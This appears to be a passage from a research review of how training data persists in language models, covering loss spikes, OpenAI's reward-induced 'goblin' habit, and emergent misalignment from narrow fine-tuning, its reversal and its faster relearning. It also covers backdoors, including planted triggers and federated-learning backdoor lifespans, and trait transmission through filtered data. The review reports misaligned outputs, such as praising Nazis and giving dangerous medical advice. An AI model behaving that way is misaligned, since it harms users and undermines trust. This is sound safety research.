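Skipping data could have prevented the spikes just by slightly changing the weights for every later batch, even if the skipped data wasn't to blame. PaLM's developers tested the batches themselves by training on them again from different checkpoints. The spikes did not recur, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), so the batches alone can't have caused them.

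### Spikes without unusual data

Part of the explanation lies in the running averages that Adam keeps of each weight's gradient g and of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Leaving out some small corrections, each step then subtracts ηm/√v from the weight. The effective learning rate is η/√v, which grows when recent gradients have been small. Plain gradient descent is unstable when η times the curvature λ exceeds 2. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, derive a similar limit for Adam. Training is stable only while

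(η/√v) λ < 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

and the right-hand side is 38 for the usual β₁ of 0.9.

To show how Adam crosses this limit, they ran it on the function ½θ², which has one parameter, constant curvature and no data. As θ approached the minimum, the gradients shrank, v shrank with them, and the effective learning rate rose until it passed the limit at step 782. The gradients then began to grow. This should have raised v and shortened the steps, but with β₂ = 0.99 the older, smaller gradients still dominated the average, so v kept falling by about 1% per step. v began to rise only at step 845, and the loss then recovered. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v adjusted quickly and the loss only oscillated.

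The same thing seems to happen in language models. Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and got fewer spikes when they lowered β₂ from 0.999. Before the spike they examined most closely, the gradients in some layers had become unusually small. They accept that the shape of the loss surface probably also contributes, and they didn't measure curvature in models much larger than this one.

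Chen and colleagues describe a slower kind of spike, which they call a time bomb. The last layer of a language model gives every possible token a score, and Adam can make all the scores drift in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. But computers usually calculate the scores with 16-bit numbers, which represent small differences poorly when the scores are large. After long training, the rounding errors become big enough to make the loss climb and never recover. The researchers' small test models stayed stable when the last layer was computed with 32-bit numbers.

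Neither mechanism requires a strange batch, although such a batch can still trigger a spike. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Molybog and colleagues, in which gradients and v in a model's early layers shrank almost to zero and then jumped when a large gradient arrived.

### Adam's memory of an extreme gradient

A batch can also affect later steps through Adam's averages. Its squared gradient enters the running average v with a weight of 1 − β₂, and this contribution is multiplied by β₂ at every later step. It therefore halves every ln 2/(−ln β₂) steps, which is about 14 steps at β₂ = 0.95 and 693 at β₂ = 0.999.

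Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1, except in one batch, where it is 100. Suppose also that β₁ is 0.9 and nothing limits the size of the gradient.

| | β₂ = 0.95 | β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of the extreme gradient in v | 14 steps | 693 steps |
| Initial reduction in the effect of ordinary gradients | 22-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Steps until ordinary gradients dominate v again | About 120 | About 2,300 |
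| Total distance the extreme gradient moves the weight | About 6η | About 30η |

An ordinary gradient moves this weight by η in total. The extreme gradient is 100 times larger but moves it only 6 times as far with the shorter memory (β₂ = 0.95) and 30 times as far with the longer one, because it also raises v, and Adam divides each update by √v. The shorter memory limits the movement more because a larger share of the squared gradient enters v immediately. It also slows ordinary learning more, but for a much shorter time. With the shorter memory, practically nothing of the extreme gradient remains in Adam's averages after 500 steps, so any effect that lasts longer must be in the weights.

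Gradient clipping limits the damage further by shortening an extreme gradient before it reaches Adam's averages. If the gradient's usual length is 0.2 and the clipping threshold is 1, an extreme batch counts for at most five times as much as an ordinary one. But clipping cannot stop an instability that builds up over many steps of normal size. *K2-Horizon* reports many spikes in a 375-billion-parameter model despite a clipping threshold of 1, which took effect in only 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pretraining and 0.5% in the second. The gradient's length before clipping predicted a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand, when the spike may already have begun.

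### Skipping batches and filtering text

Chen and colleagues tested whether skipping the batch blamed for a loss spike prevents spikes. They trained small models at unusually high learning rates to provoke fast spikes, in which the loss rises abruptly and then recovers. Whenever the loss on a batch was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average, they skipped the batch and restored an earlier state of the optimizer. This only delayed the spikes, because another batch soon set one off. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

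They also looked for the worst prediction at the peak of one spike and found it in a passage about the commemoration of a war, from validation data the model had not trained on. After "The Command", the model had to predict "ery" to complete "Commandery". It put nearly all its probability on "ible" instead, for a loss of 610 nats. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. There would be little reason to filter out a passage this ordinary, and the enormous loss reflects the model's condition at that moment more than the passage itself.

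A change to the model worked much better than skipping data. Many networks include normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through them at a similar scale. When Chen and colleagues gave these layers adjustable scaling factors, fast spikes became far less severe in all five pairs of runs with matching random seeds.

Yet filtering data in advance seems to help. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of a training run to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout the context. In experiments for OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues excluded long repetitive sequences from the loss calculation, and many of the gradient spikes disappeared. Their data filter removes any document that contains a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row.

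Whether such text coincided with a spike depended on both the model and the data order. The same sequence could accompany a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, and some sequences from spiking batches also occurred in batches without spikes. In a test run set up to spike quickly, changing how the weights were initialized eliminated the loss spikes and cut the share of extreme gradient values from 0.40% to 0.03%.

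These findings fit together if a spike usually needs both an unstable model and a trigger. Filtering removes many triggers before the model trains on them, while skipping a batch after the model has become unstable removes only one, and another will soon follow. The high learning rates that Chen and colleagues used may have made their models so unstable that almost any batch could set off a spike. At ordinary learning rates, triggers may be rarer, and skipping a few batches could give the model time to stabilize, which might be why skipping worked for PaLM.

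The data that triggers a spike is also hard to recognise by its content. The ten experiments that Bordt and Pawelczyk combined in one training run caused no significant spikes in the loss or the gradient. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), researchers training models on chemical data could not trace their spikes to particular examples, and the spikes came back after they reshuffled the data. Moving the normalization layers and lowering β₂ prevented the spikes.

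Even the last update before a spike may not determine whether the spike happens. In *EnergyCal*, Fujitake (2026) returned to checkpoints saved just before two spikes in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, an alternative to Adam. Freezing the groups of weights most suspected of causing the spikes for one step made no useful difference. In the first case, the loss rose from 4.19 to 6.32 with or without the freeze. The rest of the model still learned from the batch, so freezing those weights was not equivalent to skipping the batch.

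### Kept and erased branches in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* provides the most detailed public record of loss spikes in a large model. The developers pretrained the 375-billion-parameter flagship in two phases with different data mixtures. Each phase had a short warm-up followed by a constant learning rate. They saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and monitoring software restarted the run from the latest checkpoint when the loss stayed too high. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint than the latest counts as a rollback.

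Each time training returns to a checkpoint, it continues along a new branch, and the steps after the checkpoint on the old branch do not contribute to the final model. *K2-Horizon* counts spikes on both branches. A spike begins when the loss is more than five typical deviations above its recent median and ends when the loss has stayed less than two deviations above the median for three steps.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
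|---|---|---|
| Steps | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Spikes on the kept branch | 83 | 71 |
| Spikes on erased branches | 184 | 38 |
| Share of spikes erased | 69% | 35% |
| Rollbacks | 29 | 11 |
| Deepest rollback, in steps | 4,217 | 3,761 |

The erased counts include repeated attempts at the same steps, so they overcount separate problems. Most spikes on the kept branch were short, and half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer.

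One of the erased branches contains a much longer spike. At step 84,114 of phase 1, the loss began to climb from about 0.9, and it reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had not returned to normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. The developers resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch passed through the same steps without a spike.

A loss spike can recur when training restarts from a checkpoint shortly before it. A spike close to step 199,555 raised the loss roughly twentyfold, from 0.9 to 18, and training went back to the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten such restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked between that step and step 199,542. The spikes stopped only after a rollback to step 196,000. The new branch passed those steps without a spike, and so did four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably from a checkpoint that the new branch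 had saved.

More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past the spike near 200,520 only after rolling back to step 200,000.

*K2-Horizon* mentions no skipped data in this stretch. If the replays used the same batches in the same order, the batches around step 199,540 triggered a spike in the model restarted from weights saved 40 steps earlier, but not in the one retrained from step 196,000. The two models had trained on the same data, so small numerical differences between the runs may be why only one spiked. The near-identical runs in the butterfly experiments drifted apart for similar reasons, although mostly much earlier in training.

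Among the smaller models in the same family, the 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step, as did the 7B and 32B models. Counting both kept and erased branches, the 3.7B model had 226 spikes and the 36B model 33, while the 7B model had 509 and the 32B model 105. If bad batches alone caused the spikes, the models in each pair should have spiked about equally often. The models differ in size, and some also in architecture or learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show why the larger ones spiked less. Anyone could use the public training logs to check how many spikes occur at the same step in both models of a pair.

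The timing of the spikes also suggests that the learning rate affects them. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell during pretraining, 91% of spikes occurred in the first 40% of the run, compared with between 43% and 67% in the runs with a constant rate. The developers suspect that the long period at a constant rate allowed spikes to continue late into training.

### Final models with and without spikes

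Developers often judge how serious a spike is by how long it lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last only a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. The Ling developers skip the affected update but mix its data back into later batches, so they evidently still consider the data usable. *K2-V2* (2025), about an earlier 70-billion-parameter model from the K2 team, also separates narrow spikes from wide ones. Its developers rolled back only after wide spikes, because these had sometimes reduced the model's performance on other tasks.

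In theory, a spike might have a lasting effect on a model even when the loss recovers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a two-parameter model whose loss surface resembles a channel with steep walls at one end and gentle ones at the other. Training starts at the steep end and overshoots, bouncing between the walls. With a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The bouncing also moves the parameters along the channel until they settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the stability limit of 2/0.95 ≈ 2.11. The loss is then low again, but the parameters are in a flatter region than before. Whether spikes in large models work like this is an open question.

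*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments with small language models, the loss did not return to its original path after a spike. The loss did return to that path when the researchers averaged the weights of three checkpoints from before the spike and resumed training from the result. The experiments show that a spike can cause a lasting increase in loss, at least if it is severe enough to derail the run, but they don't show how the model's answers would have differed.

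*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 complete training runs of Pythia models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Only two runs ended with an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410M models, and they were the only runs in which the researchers saw loss spikes. However, each seed changed the initial weights and the composition of every batch, and these differences could have caused both the spikes and the unusual accuracy.

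Fujitake comes closer to isolating the effect of spikes on the final loss by comparing runs with the same initial weights, data order and learning rate. A method that shortens some of the updates cut the average number of spikes per run from 11.7 to between 1.7 and 3.0, depending on its setting, but improved the final loss by only about 0.004 nats per token. Roughly ten spikes therefore seem to have done these models very little harm. However, the method also changed many updates unrelated to spikes, which could have hidden some of the harm.

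*K2-Horizon* reports that at one checkpoint during mid-training of the 3.7B model, scores had dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. If a model's abilities can change this much without a visible change in its loss, a return to normal loss after a spike is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

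None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a spike on a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. That would require training two copies of a model, only one of which has spiked, through the rest of pretraining and the same post-training. Even then, as in the butterfly experiments, a difference between them might be unrelated to the text in the triggering batch.

Rollbacks make this evidence scarce. The flagship's developers were willing to leave in most of the 154 spikes on its kept branches, so its good benchmark results can't show that the erased spikes would also have been harmless. The branch with the excursion to 5.4 would have made a good comparison with another branch that passed through the same steps without a spike, but the first branch ended only 433 steps after the excursion began.

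## Habits learned from a small part of post-training

Loss spikes show up during training, but developers often notice a strange behaviour from post-training first and then have to work out which part of training caused it. OpenAI had to trace such a cause after several generations of its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### A reward for goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Mentions of these creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, mostly in conversations where the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting gave the model a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

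The prompt explained only part of the habit. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. To use invented numbers, the rate might triple from 3% to 9% of answers with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it. The second increase is hard to notice in any one conversation, but it affects far more conversations.

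The 2.5% figure is a share of ChatGPT's use, so it doesn't measure how much of the training encouraged the habit. Training also rewarded mentions of goblins repeatedly, because each reward made the model more likely to mention them again. The habit therefore came from a small but repeated training signal rather than a handful of examples.

### Renewal through the models' own answers

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less. The drop happened because the personality's prompt was no longer used, so it isn't evidence that the model had forgotten the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and its SFT data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had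 also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop. The reward makes goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers end up in the SFT data, and a model trained on that data becomes more likely to mention goblins.

Imitation alone would normally weaken such a habit. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 6% of its answers, and its answers make up half of the next model's SFT data. If the other half never mentions goblins, a model that imitates the mixture will mention them in 3% of its answers, and the next model, trained the same way, in 1.5%. The habit grows only if something more than doubles the rate each time. A reward for mentioning goblins could do this, and so could selecting training answers that mention goblins disproportionately often. OpenAI does not report a run that separates these two causes, so how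 much each contributed to GPT-5.5's habit is unknown. If GPT-5.5 started from fresh weights, the habit must have come entirely from its own data and rewards, because its weights would hold nothing from earlier models.

To stop the habit, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it had to rely on an extra instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned mentions of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction does not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references back.

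Filtering out words associated with a trait may not stop it from passing between models. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 behave badly by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model behave badly. It is unclear whether a habit of mentioning goblins would also pass through filtered data, especially if most of the data came from other sources.

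### Narrow training with broad effects

The insecure code came from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers changes a model's behaviour much more widely. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not.

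The usual test is to ask the model open questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also looked for directions in GPT-4o's internal activity that became stronger after the training, and found one that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

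One proposed explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice also changes a model's other behaviour is that pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of character. Imitating a character who would give bad advice makes the fine-tuning answers more probable, so training strengthens that character, along with its other behaviour. If this is right, the bad examples mostly strengthen something the model had already learned, which could make the change quick to produce and quick to reverse.

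### The share of bad data

Wang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers to find out how many it takes to cause misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% (1,500 examples) for health advice and at 75% (4,500) for code. At 5%, or about 300 examples, the models showed no misalignment on the test, but the internal direction linked to dubious characters had already become stronger.

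The rest of the data in that experiment was correct answers on the same subject. Dubiński and colleagues instead mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Some misalignment appeared even with only 5% insecure code.

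The benign chat apparently taught the models to behave well in chat but not in contexts that resembled the code. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. This resembles a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose.

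Mixing benign chat into the training data does not always hide misalignment. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chats, and the model gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of the test questions. Bad medical advice looks like ordinary chat, which may make it harder for the model to keep the two apart, though the model and training method also differed from those of Dubiński and colleagues.

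Epifano then either deleted some of the bad answers before training or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers barely reduced misalignment, partly because every run had the same number of training steps, so the model saw the remaining examples more often. The model trained on bad answers only about a third fewer times, but even that cut would have mattered more if the effect were proportional to the dose, as it was for likelihoods in OLMo 2. Misalignment seems to level off once there are enough bad examples, so removing some of them makes little difference.

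Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and then adding correct answers to new medical questions gave an intermediate result of 23.1%. Some of the benefit therefore came from good medical advice in general, and the rest probably from correcting the answers to the original questions.

### Reversal with about a hundred examples

A little further fine-tuning can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

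The reversal was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while data from the same subject also undoes more of the original training.

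The choice of benign data often has little effect on the standard test of misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports results for a grid of 12 sources of misalignment and 12 kinds of benign retraining, in which misalignment was low after most kinds of retraining, whatever the source. In Epifano's experiments, though, a short round of corrected medical answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of ordinary chat. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the examples that had caused the misalignment.

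At least one case of rapid recovery was largely an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the recovery looked lasting. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round made the model misaligned again. Other experiments on reversal may need the same check, because a model can learn to write longer answers from very few examples.

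### Faster relearning

A model that behaves normally again after benign training may still be easier to misalign a second time. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this in three stages. They trained models on bad advice for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on good advice until the misalignment rate was back within three percentage points of its original level, and then on bad advice again. The longer the first stage was, the faster misalignment came back in the third. The same happened with safe answers to harmful requests and with positive or negative film reviews.

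Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming (it is unrelated to the way a false fact can prime a keyword). A simplified version of their theory shows how it could work. Let S be the probability of an aligned answer, and suppose that the model has to choose only one token. Let a and b be the probabilities of the individual tokens among aligned and misaligned answers respectively, and p the probabilities in the training data. One training step then changes S by about

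ΔS = η S(1 − S) [(a − b)·p − S Σa² + (1 − S) Σb²]

where the sums run over all tokens. The first term in the brackets measures whether the training data look more like the model's aligned answers or its misaligned ones. The other two depend only on the model's current answers, and pull S back from whichever side it is on.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are misaligned, both before the first stage and after the second, and the bad data always contain the same token. That token makes up 10% of the misaligned answers before the first stage and 80% after it. The benign training makes misaligned answers rare again but, in this example, doesn't change what they look like. When the bad data return, the first term is therefore −0.8 instead of the original −0.1, and misalignment initially grows roughly eight times as fast as it did in the first stage. The token's overall probability has risen from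 0.5% to 4%, although the model misbehaves no more often than before.

Huang and colleagues found that the first-stage data had become more likely under models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point. The table shows the increase for Gemma 2 2B in nats per token, averaged over three runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Bad advice | Safe answers | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
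| 128 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

These gains are measured against the original model, not a copy trained only on the second stage, so the second stage itself may account for part of them. Training on negative film reviews, for example, presumably makes positive ones more likely too. The increase from one row to the next is better evidence of a specific trace. That increase is steady for safe answers and small for film reviews. For bad advice it is too noisy to be convincing, so the faster relearning is stronger evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a trace.

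*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that over several rounds of training, it became harder both to remove a model's safety training and to restore it.

Some misbehaviour can also remain in contexts that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. But 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. The helpful chat examples had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even in the context where it was most likely to appear.

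### Millions of documents about AI behaviour

Much larger amounts of data can have effects that later training hardly reduces. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems changes how a model behaves in the role of an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on 50 billion. For one model, about 1% of the tokens in both stages came from synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a risky choice and acts well. These made up 5.5 billion tokens in roughly 7.5 million documents, about 30,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor.

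The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time when trained without the synthetic documents and 9% of the time when trained with them. On scenarios they had written no documents for, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the test is simple, and a choice between two written options may not predict what a model would do as an agent.

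All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT data. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. The gap had shrunk from 36 to 25 percentage points, so about 70% of it remained, although the two tests used different instructions.

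Documents about badly behaved AIs had a weaker and less durable effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but only on scenarios the documents covered. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. Each condition had only one training run, so it is hard to know how reliable this reversal is.

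The good documents worked almost as well when the model saw them late. In another version, the researchers added a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, after mid-training. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. About a tenth as much synthetic data therefore had nearly the same final effect, though it made up half of the text in the final stage instead of 1%.

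To see whether the effect would fade, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels, probably because neither kind of data has much to do with how an AI should behave. But training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned such models on narrowly harmful data.

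## How to measure persistence

The experiments described so far measured persistence in nats per token, successful triggers, correct answers and misaligned choices. Any of these can be converted to a percentage of the effect that remains, but the percentages are hard to compare. A missing control can also create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

### A protocol and the errors it prevents

| Element | Error it prevents |
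|---|---|
| A twin that trains on the same batches, apart from the example | Crediting the example with what other data taught |
| Similar examples, with a coin toss deciding which ones to hold out | Mistaking a shift in a whole topic for memory of one text |
| Frequent checkpoints, especially just after the example | Missing the peak, which makes retention look too high |
| Several random seeds | Mistaking a chance difference between two runs for an effect of the content |
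| Tests of likelihood, behaviour and relearning speed | Declaring an effect gone because one test cannot detect it |
| The same tests before and after post-training | Mistaking a missing skill for a missing trace, or a temporary effect for one that reaches users |

The peak comes some steps after the example because Adam's running average continues to apply part of the example's gradient, so Chang and colleagues look for the highest likelihood within 50 steps. By then, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the gradient's contribution to that average is left. Banaei and colleagues had checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. For a document inserted after step 23,000 of their run, the only later checkpoint was the final one, so its measured peak and final effect are the same and its retention is necessarily 100%.

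Sparse checkpoints can also miss a temporary dip. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a language model invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 others. With widely spaced checkpoints, the model's remaining advantage on the old facts appeared lowest at step 250, at 1.1 to 1.5 nats. Closer checkpoints showed that it had fallen to about 0.4 nats around step 100 and then partly recovered without further training on the old facts.

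Any small change can make two training runs diverge in random directions, so a single pair of runs that differ only in whether they include the outlier example can't show how much of the difference comes from the example's content. Repeating the comparison with different random seeds separates the two effects.

### Retention, half-life and lifespan

Let τ(k) be the difference between a run and its twin k steps after the peak. Retention is then

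R(k) = τ(k) / τ(0)

and the half-life is the number of steps until R falls to 50%. Chang and colleagues use a similar ratio, but they subtract the model's own likelihood before the first exposure instead of a twin's, so any general improvement counts as retention. A ratio also becomes unstable when the peak is close to zero, and they had to discard outliers for this reason. Averaging the effects over all examples before dividing mostly avoids the problem.

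Other definitions use a threshold. Jagielski and colleagues say that a training algorithm (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after the algorithm last used it, a privacy attack A succeeds at a rate no higher than α. For membership inference on equal numbers of seen and unseen examples, α could be 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The definition depends on the attack, so an example that counts as forgotten under a weak attack may still be detectable with a better one. An example that the model never memorized also counts as forgotten, at k = 0.

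In 2022, Jagielski and colleagues used this definition to help show that image, speech and language models gradually lose the details of examples they no longer see. They planted random strings in the training data and measured exposure, which is roughly the number of times an attacker can halve the list of possible strings by ranking them by loss. One speech model trained for 50,000 steps, making many passes over data that contained 20 copies of each string. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the first 10,000 steps without the strings, and to about 2 after another 40,000. In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure for a batch of planted strings fell to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps.

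They also found that image classifiers forgot repeated and difficult examples more slowly. With ten repetitions, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%, but with one repetition it was already below 70% after 200 steps. They acknowledge that some of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an example that starts further above a threshold takes longer to reach it than one that starts closer, even if both fade at the same relative speed.

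Their theory suggests that randomness in training causes the forgetting. For a model that estimates an average from randomly drawn data, they proved that an upper bound on how well anyone can tell which example came first shrinks in proportion to 1/k. But an attacker who knew every batch and its order could repeat the training with and without the example and compare the results. Against a small classifier of clothing images, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 further passes through the data, so the example had left a difference in the weights that ordinary attacks could not recognise.

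Research on backdoors has its own threshold measure. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server, so an attacker who controls a few devices can insert a backdoor and then drop out. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, define a backdoor's lifespan as the time until its accuracy falls below a threshold, normally 50%. In one of their tests, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds of training and reached 0% after 24, so lowering the threshold to zero would more than double its measured lifespan. They describe lifespan as ending the first time accuracy drops below the threshold, but their formula uses the last time it is above. The two definitions nearly agree for a backdoor that fades steadily, but could differ widely for an effect that disappears and returns, like the email addresses in the experiments of Borkar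 and colleagues.

A threshold and a ratio can rank the same two curves differently. Suppose backdoor P's success rate starts at 100% and halves every 1,000 steps, while backdoor Q's starts at 60% and halves every 2,000.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Retention after 1,000 steps | 50% | 71% |
| Steps until the rate falls below 50% | 1,000 | 530 |
| Steps until the rate falls below 20% | 2,320 | 3,170 |

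Q has the longer half-life, but P has the longer lifespan at the usual threshold. With a threshold of 20%, Q lasts longer on both measures. A developer who wants to know how often users will trigger a backdoor needs the actual rates, while someone studying how forgetting works may care more about the ratio. Publishing the peak and the whole curve lets readers calculate either.

### Fitting a curve to the OLMo 2 figures

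A half-life describes a whole curve only if the effect loses the same share of its remaining size at every step. Retention R after k steps is then e^(−λk), with a constant rate λ = −ln R / k. With each pooled OLMo 2 figure placed at the middle of its range of steps, retention is 68% after 1,500 steps, 39% after 5,000 and 19% after 14,000. The corresponding rates are about 2.6, 1.9 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per step, or half-lives of about 2,700, 3,700 and 5,800 steps, so no single half-life fits all three figures.

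*FOREVER* (2026), which proposes a method for replaying old examples to language models as they learn new tasks, reports the same slowdown, with forgetting about seven times as fast early in training as later.

In power-law forgetting, the relative rate of loss falls as time passes. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, use the form

R(k) = (1 + γk)^(−β)

where γ sets the timescale and β the steepness. With β = 1 and γ = 1/3,200, this gives 68%, 39% and 19%, the same as the OLMo 2 figures after rounding. The effect would halve after 3,200 steps, halve again after a further 6,400, and again after 12,800 more.

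A good fit to three points is weak evidence for a formula, though. An exponential that falls towards a permanent floor of 17% instead of zero comes within a few percentage points of the same figures.

| | 1,500 steps | 5,000 steps | 14,000 steps | Predicted at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 68% | 39% | 19% | |
| Exponential with the middle rate | 75% | 39% | 7% | Practically 0% |
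| Power law | 68% | 39% | 19% | 3% |
| Exponential with a floor | 70% | 36% | 18% | 17% |

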